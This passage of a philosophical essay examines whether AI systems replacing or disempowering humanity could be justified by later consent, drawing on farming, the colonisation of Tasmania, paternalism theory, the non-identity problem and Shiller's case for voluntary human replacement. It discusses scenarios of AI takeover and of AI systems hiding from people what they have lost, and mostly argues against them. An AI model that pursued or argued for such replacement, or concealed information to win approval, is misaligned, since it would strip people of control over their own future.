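Winner's earlier book *Autonomous Technology* criticized what he called technological somnambulism. *Can Technologies Represent Their Publics?* (Brown 2007) explains this as the widespread assumption that technologies are morally neutral tools. People who think this way sleepwalk into changes they would debate at length if a government proposed them as laws.

Canada tried something like Winner's approach in the 1970s, when companies wanted to build a gas pipeline through the north. The judge Thomas Berger held hearings in about thirty remote communities, and *No innovation without representation* notes that radio stations covered the hearings in English, French and Indigenous languages. Berger then advised the government to delay the pipeline for ten years so that it could settle Indigenous land claims first. The people affected had no veto, but they were heard while the government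 could still reject the pipeline.

Public hearings could be limited to the most important changes, just as legislatures concentrate on what matters most, and a change in who holds power on Earth would matter more than any pipeline. No society could hold hearings on every new technology, and nobody wants one for a minor invention. When farm workers sued the University of California over its research on machines like the tomato harvester, the university replied that accepting their case would mean ending all research with any practical use. Hearings might also mostly protect established trades. If Britain had let hand spinners block every spinning machine, it might have stayed poor for much longer.

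If Winner is right, the commoners who lost their grazing and the weavers who lost their trade had a legitimate complaint about how others made those decisions, even if the machines were worth having. The successionist's examples of changes that no one agreed to would then be examples of grievances. British women could not vote in a general election until 1918, but their exclusion from earlier elections did not justify excluding them from later ones.

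## Whether anyone affected is left afterwards

People can seek redress for a change, or come to approve of it, only if some of them survive it. British weavers petitioned Parliament, families downwind of the Trinity test campaigned until Congress paid them, and some people who had worked in the mills as children lived to approve of how industry turned out. If AI killed everyone, no human could do any of this. Many people consider this the decisive difference between AI succession and the changes that successionists compare it to.

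However, a wrong does not become acceptable just because some people survive it. A murder is no less wrong if the victim's brother is alive to report it. Survivors matter to consent only if they can give it late, by accepting afterwards something no one asked them about beforehand. Philosophers developed this idea in the 1970s in debates about paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good.

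### The theory of later consent

Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, held that parents should restrict a child only in ways that the child will later come to accept. He was more cautious about adults. He saw nothing to gain from disguising coercion, as some philosophers had, by arguing that it doesn't really go against an irrational person's will because he would agree if he were rational. Dworkin asked which limits on their own freedom rational people would accept in advance, as insurance against bad decisions. He thought they would have most reason to insure against choices that are dangerous, far-reaching and hard to reverse. One of his examples is a compulsory waiting period before suicide.

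Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, went further and based her whole theory on actual consent. She held that people have a right against interference but can give it up before or after the interference. Her test for later consent, quoted by Van De Veer (1979) in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, requires that the person either consent explicitly or be disposed to consent, on request or on learning some relevant fact. Carter also ruled out consent that the interference itself produces. Someone who brainwashes a person, distorts her desires or hides information from her can't appeal to her later agreement, as Phipps-Morgan (2012) explains in *Autonomy and Paternalism*.

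Even with this safeguard, the theory has serious problems. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, imagines a patient who needs surgery on a broken nose and tells the surgeon not to do any cosmetic work, but the surgeon does it anyway, correctly predicting that the patient will love the result. Sun thinks the surgeon has still seriously wronged him, and would have even if the patient had been upset at first and stopped minding years later. This challenges Chwang's view that not minding afterwards can amount to consent. Phipps-Morgan also reports the philosopher Douglas Husak's objection that people are free to make choices no one could have expected, so acting on even a well-founded prediction that someone will consent can override a decision that was hers to make.

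Farming fails Carter's test for a simpler reason. In her theory, the person who suffered the interference is the one who later consents, and the displaced foragers are long dead. The farmers weren't being paternalistic either, since they didn't take the land for the foragers' own good.

The case for consent after the fact is slightly stronger for industrialization, because some mill workers could later accept what had been done to them personally. But most people who now approve of farming and industry are approving of what happened to someone else. Their approval is evidence that the results were good, but it isn't consent to the changes.

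### Being glad of what one exists because of

What the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem weakens this approval even as evidence. Each person grew from one particular egg and sperm, so if their parents had met at a slightly different time, or not at all, that person would not have been born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* points out that if your forebears had behaved differently, you would very probably never have existed. Farming has influenced who meets whom for about 12,000 years, so without it no one now alive would have been born.

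Parfit showed how strange the results can be with a case called Depletion, described in an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. A community uses up its resources instead of conserving them. People live slightly better for the next two centuries and much worse after that. But the policy changes who is born, so the people who live worse would not have existed under conservation. If their lives are still worth living, the policy has not made them worse off, yet most people think it was wrong.

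The people born after Depletion might also be glad that it happened. If the early farmers had killed ten times as many foragers, different people would be alive today, with their own friends and children, and they would probably be about as glad of their history as we are of ours. If people would approve of almost any past that led to them, their approval can't show that their past was good.

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace illustrates this kind of gladness with the example of a girl of 14 who decides to have a baby, though she can't look after it properly. Years later she loves her child and can't wish that she had decided otherwise. Wallace (2016), in *Précis of The View from Here*, says that her love commits her to affirming the decision, meaning that, looking back, she prefers to have made it. But the decision was still wrong when she made it, and her love does not justify it afterwards.

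Wallace thinks this commitment extends far into the past. If two of your ancestors met in a refugee camp, loving your sister may commit you to affirming the war that put them there. He concludes that our attachments may commit us to affirming terrible atrocities, and calls this a modest form of nihilism. Thomas Nagel, reviewing *The View from Here* in the London Review of Books, finds this conclusion extravagant. He suggests that our affirmation has something like a statute of limitations, so that we can take the distant past as given and be glad or regretful only about what came later.

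Barnett's gladness that his ancestors took up farming gives little support to the precedent argument, whether Wallace or Nagel is right. On Wallace's account, Barnett would have to affirm the change however badly it had gone. Barnett can love his own life without taking any view of the change if Nagel is right.

People can still judge the past on other grounds. Many descendants of enslaved Africans would not exist if the slave trade had not brought their ancestors together, and they have no difficulty condemning it. Someone could likewise defend modern life by noting that perhaps half of all children once died before adulthood, while in rich countries fewer than one in a hundred do now. This is a good argument, and it doesn't depend on consent or on the speaker being glad to exist.

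### What the approval of AI successors would be worth

Suppose AI systems replaced humanity and, a thousand years later, all of them thought it was for the best. A successionist could say that their approval would count as much as our approval of farming, since we too approve of a change that harmed others and led to our existence.

There are reasons to give AI successors' approval of replacing humanity less weight than people's approval of farming today. Some of the people who approve of farming descend partly from foragers, and all of them belong to the species that went through the change. They can imagine being hungry or losing a child in either way of life. If humans died out, no member of the species that was replaced would be left to judge the change. And if the successors had no conscious experience, they would not feel the approval they expressed.

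The AIs' makers might also have chosen their opinions. Carter's rule excludes consent that the interference produces, so it would clearly exclude the consent of an AI that a company had trained to welcome human extinction. An AI that formed its opinions in a world where the replacement had already happened is a harder case. Chwang discusses a similar problem with children in religious cults. Brainwashing changes the mind of someone who already had an opinion, and he thinks the earlier opinion should count for more. But children in cults never had an earlier opinion, and neither did children whose parents raised them well. Chwang thinks the difference between the two groups must lie in how they came by their views, particularly whether their own reasoning played a part, though he admits that he leaves this vague.

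By that standard, an AI that studied the evidence and could have reached a different conclusion would be a better judge than one whose makers had fixed its conclusion in advance. It might even judge humanity's replacement better than we can judge the shift to farming, because it could have detailed records of human life, while we know the first foragers mainly from their bones and tools. But it could still judge only the results, and could not waive a claim that belonged to the people it replaced.

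If AI systems owed their existence to human extinction, their disapproval of it would be more informative than their approval, because they would have no obvious motive for calling it a terrible wrong. Similarly, we learn very little when an heir says that his uncle's will was fair, but we should listen if he says that it was forged. The AI systems' disapproval would still come too late to help anyone.

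### Tasmania

Entire populations have been destroyed before, many of them by colonial settlement. For more than a century, writers have compared this to replacement by a superior intelligence. H. G. Wells began *The War of the Worlds* (1898) by asking whether humans could complain if Martians exterminated them, when Europeans had done the same to the Tasmanians.

Aboriginal people had lived in Tasmania for about 40,000 years when the British settled there in 1803. Historians disagree about their number, but it was probably several thousand. Settlers took their hunting grounds for sheep, and sealers and settlers abducted women and children. By the late 1820s the two sides were at war. The governor, George Arthur, declared martial law in 1828. Two years later he sent about 2,200 men across the island in a line to drive Aboriginal people out of the settled districts, but the men caught only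 two people.

By then violence and disease had left only a few hundred Aboriginal people alive. A government agent, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded most of them to move to Flinders Island, north of Tasmania, where most soon died. In 1846 several survivors petitioned Queen Victoria. They wrote that they were not prisoners but had given up their country under an agreement with Arthur, and had kept their side of it. The government had therefore obtained a kind of consent, but from people who had seen most of their relatives die. They had nowhere safe to go, which put them in much the same position as Hume's passenger on the ship.

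The people in charge knew what might happen. In 1830 the minister responsible for the colonies warned Arthur that a policy aimed at exterminating the Aboriginal people would leave an "indelible stain" on the British government. Charles Darwin, who visited in 1836, blamed the conflict on the infamous conduct of some of his countrymen, but he also thought that no longer having a native population was a great advantage to the colony.

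Wells was wrong to think that the Tasmanians had disappeared. When Truganini died in 1876, officials announced that she had been the last of them. But Fanny Cochrane Smith, another Aboriginal Tasmanian, lived until 1905 and had 11 children. Other families descended from Aboriginal women who had lived with sealers on nearby islands. In the 2021 census, about 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander.

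For much of the twentieth century, however, the state government maintained that Tasmania had no Aboriginal people and therefore no one to return land to. Aboriginal Tasmanians spent decades proving that they existed. In 1976 they cremated Truganini's remains and scattered the ashes at sea, as she had wished. Tasmania's parliament returned 12 pieces of land in 1995, and in 2006 it agreed to compensate Aboriginal people whom officials had taken from their families as children.

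Many of these descendants would not exist without the colonization they condemn. A man descended from a sealer and a woman the sealer abducted would not have been born without the abduction. He can still call it a crime and ask for his people's land. So people can still have complaints despite the non-identity problem, although some are harder to state. He would be wrong to say that he would have been better off without colonization, but he may be right that others took what belonged to his people and still have it.

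Most Tasmanians today have no Aboriginal ancestors. They presumably like living there, and few would want to reverse the settlement and move away. Hardly anyone thinks this excuses what the settlers did. So we already reject the argument that a transformation was acceptable because the people who live there now are glad of it, at least when we know the victims' names and can speak to their descendants. We may not condemn the spread of farming in the same way partly because the foragers it displaced in Denmark have no one to speak for them.

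The four questions have clear answers for Tasmania. The British government and the settlers decided. Aboriginal people resisted and lost. Their descendants have recovered a little of the land and are still there to judge the result. Tasmania is a poor precedent for a successionist to cite, because people condemn what happened there. But critics can't call the destruction of a people unprecedented either, though no one has yet destroyed every people.

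### From killing to having no more children

None of these precedents could justify an AI takeover that killed people. Each person has a right not to be killed, and killing them violates that right whether or not anyone else survives. If a killing were wrong only when there were survivors, a killer could make it permissible by killing everyone else too.

Some successionists want the replacement to be gradual and voluntary. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that we should arrange our own extinction once we can make artificial creatures whose lives are much better than ours. He rejects forcing this on anyone and does not want anyone to commit suicide. Instead, each generation would be smaller than the one before, until no humans remained. He thinks the last people need not be lonely, because they would have each other and their artificial descendants for company.

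Shiller assumes that artificial minds can be conscious, and that we could build them without human faults such as cruelty and aging. He starts from a principle many people accept, that it would be wrong to gain a little for ourselves by making life much worse for future generations, even if our choice also changes who is born. He sees no good reason to accept this but deny that we should give up a little to make future lives much better. Human lives use a lot of land and energy that could instead support artificial creatures with better lives. So he calls replacing ourselves "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species."

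He considers several objections. One is that hardship may give life some of its value, and he replies that we could design creatures with whatever hardships were best for them. Another is that medicine might improve humans instead of replacing them, but he expects building new minds to be easier than repairing old ones, and adds that humans would still need food. For readers who want to preserve humanity for the sake of diversity, as we preserve pandas, he offers to keep a token number of people in small communities. He also accepts that someone could reject one of the argument's assumptions because its conclusion is so hard to believe.

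Shiller leaves open whether anyone has a duty to go along with this, and he doesn't want to stop people from having children. Humanity would therefore die out voluntarily only if nearly everyone agreed, and later generations kept agreeing. If 99% of the world's 8 billion people had no children, but the other 1% had families large enough to double their numbers every generation, those 80 million would become more than 10 billion in seven generations. Shiller's plan comes closer to universal individual consent than any other form of succession, and people never gave anything like that consent to farming.

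The consent would also have to be real. A couple who can't afford a child because they lost their jobs to machines have not chosen Shiller's plan. If people wanted large families but AI systems had bought all the land, their extinction would not really be voluntary.

### Who could object if everyone agreed

If everyone agreed to be replaced and the last generation lived comfortably, it is hard to say whom this would wrong. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns approaches the question through T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. This theory holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it, because of what the principle would mean for her.

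Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why human extinction might be wrong. Extinction would prevent many people from being born, end rational life and civilization, make living people suffer or die, and cause them psychological harm. She thinks a contractualist can accept only the last two. People who never exist have no point of view from which to reject anything, and the end of civilization does not in itself harm any particular person. On this view, if extinction resulted from free choices and caused no distress, no one could reasonably object to it.

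This undermines Shiller's argument, even though it might seem to help him. If people who will never be born have no claim to exist, neither do artificial creatures who will never be built. We would do nothing wrong by dying out, but we would also have no duty to make room for them. Shiller's argument requires that the well-being of merely possible beings count, and if it does, the loss of all future human lives counts too. He can still reply that the artificial lives would be better, but then the debate returns to comparing outcomes, and consent determines only whether the method is permissible.

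In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) dispute the view, shared by Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick, that possible people have no claims. They argue that nothing in either philosopher's moral theory rules out a claim to be brought into existence. If they are right, unborn humans could object to Shiller's plan, but unbuilt machines could also object to our refusing it, and we could not satisfy all of them on one planet.

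In another paper, Kaczmarek and Beard argue that we would wrong people in the past if we let humanity die out. Those people gave up their lives, health or income for the good of those who would come after them, and we would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. This would be a wrong even if everyone alive agreed to it, because the dead have not agreed.

But many sacrifices have already achieved their purpose. A soldier who died in 1944 so that his daughter could grow up free did not die in vain if she lived to be ninety and had no children. Finneron-Burns replies to Kaczmarek and Beard that it is unclear what it means to realize the benefits of a sacrifice. Kaczmarek and Beard's argument is stronger for someone who planted oaks for people two centuries later, or founded a library meant to last forever. Even then, it is hard to believe that the living owe it to the dead to have children.

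Frick thinks extinction would be wrong for another reason. He argues that humanity has value in itself, because of abilities such as moral thought and making art, and that we have reason to preserve it as we do other valuable things. This objection doesn't depend on there being a victim, so it still applies when everyone consents. But preserving humanity may not require many people. Shiller's small communities could do it, and Frick would need to explain why that was not enough.

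The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that living people depend on the survival of humanity more than they realize. He imagines people learning that no more children will ever be born, although everyone already alive will live out a normal life. He thinks many of them would still lose interest in much of what they do. A researcher might see little point in starting work on a cancer treatment that would take forty years, and even reading and music might begin to seem empty. If Scheffler is right, even a comfortable last generation would suffer the kind of psychological harm that Finneron-Burns accepts as a reason against extinction.

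Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that artificial offspring could provide what Scheffler calls a collective afterlife, in which human-like lives continue after our own. This seems plausible for some activities. A mathematician might be content to have machines finish her proof. But a cancer treatment would be useless to machines, and a woman teaching her grandson to speak Welsh probably wouldn't be satisfied with a machine that already speaks it.

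So if humanity ends by choice, perhaps no one is wronged, but people have reasons of their own not to choose it. We can't learn from the history of farming whether those reasons outweigh the happiness of Shiller's artificial creatures, because that is a question about values.

### People who remain but no longer decide

Gradual disempowerment is harder to judge than killing or voluntary childlessness. Billions of people might still be alive afterwards, and they might say they were happy. Judged by who is left, it would look more like industrialization than extinction.

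But if people relied on AI systems for information and those systems hid what people had lost, Carter's rule would discount their approval. That approval would be harder to discount if the systems told the truth, and people had never governed themselves and didn't want to. Like Chwang's children, they would have no earlier opinion to compare with their current one.

John Stuart Mill opposed almost all paternalism, but he thought the law should refuse to enforce a contract in which a man sells himself as a slave. Dworkin points out that the man might be right that slavery is in his interest, and thinks the best reason to refuse is to protect the man's ability to make choices later. Phipps-Morgan replies that someone could consistently care more about being free to make this choice now than about being free afterwards.

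Sun raises a similar question with a real case from 2013. A woman who planned to swing from a cliff on a rope told her boyfriend to push her if she couldn't bring herself to jump. At the edge she begged him not to, but he pushed her anyway, and afterwards she was glad. Sun argues that he wronged her, because consent to what others do to our bodies must always be open to withdrawal. She doesn't extend this to property, so someone who gives away a bicycle can't demand it back a year later.

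Much depends on whether losing power is more like giving away bicycles or becoming a slave. Barnett's peaceful disempowerment sounds like the first, and he could fairly say that a person with little influence is not a slave. But if people also lost any means of defending their legal rights, they would depend on the goodwill of whoever held power, and could not withdraw their consent if that goodwill ended. Their position would then be closer to the slavery Mill wanted the law to prevent.

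If people alive now gave up political power for good, they would also be deciding for everyone born later, who had no part in the bargain. Even if a man may sell himself into slavery, he may not sell his granddaughter. Those later people might owe their existence to the bargain, and if so they could not say that it had made them worse off. But like the man descended from a sealer, they could still object to how others were treating them now. Similarly, someone born a slave has a complaint against her owner even if she exists only because her parents met on his plantation.

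Dworkin's waiting period suggests a partial remedy. A country could give AI some government powers for ten years at a time, and the powers would return to people unless they voted to renew the arrangement. Those voting to renew would know what they were approving, and people who had grown up in the meantime could vote too. Their approval would be better evidence of consent than our being glad about farming, because the voters could have refused. The arrangement would work only while people could still enforce a vote to end it.
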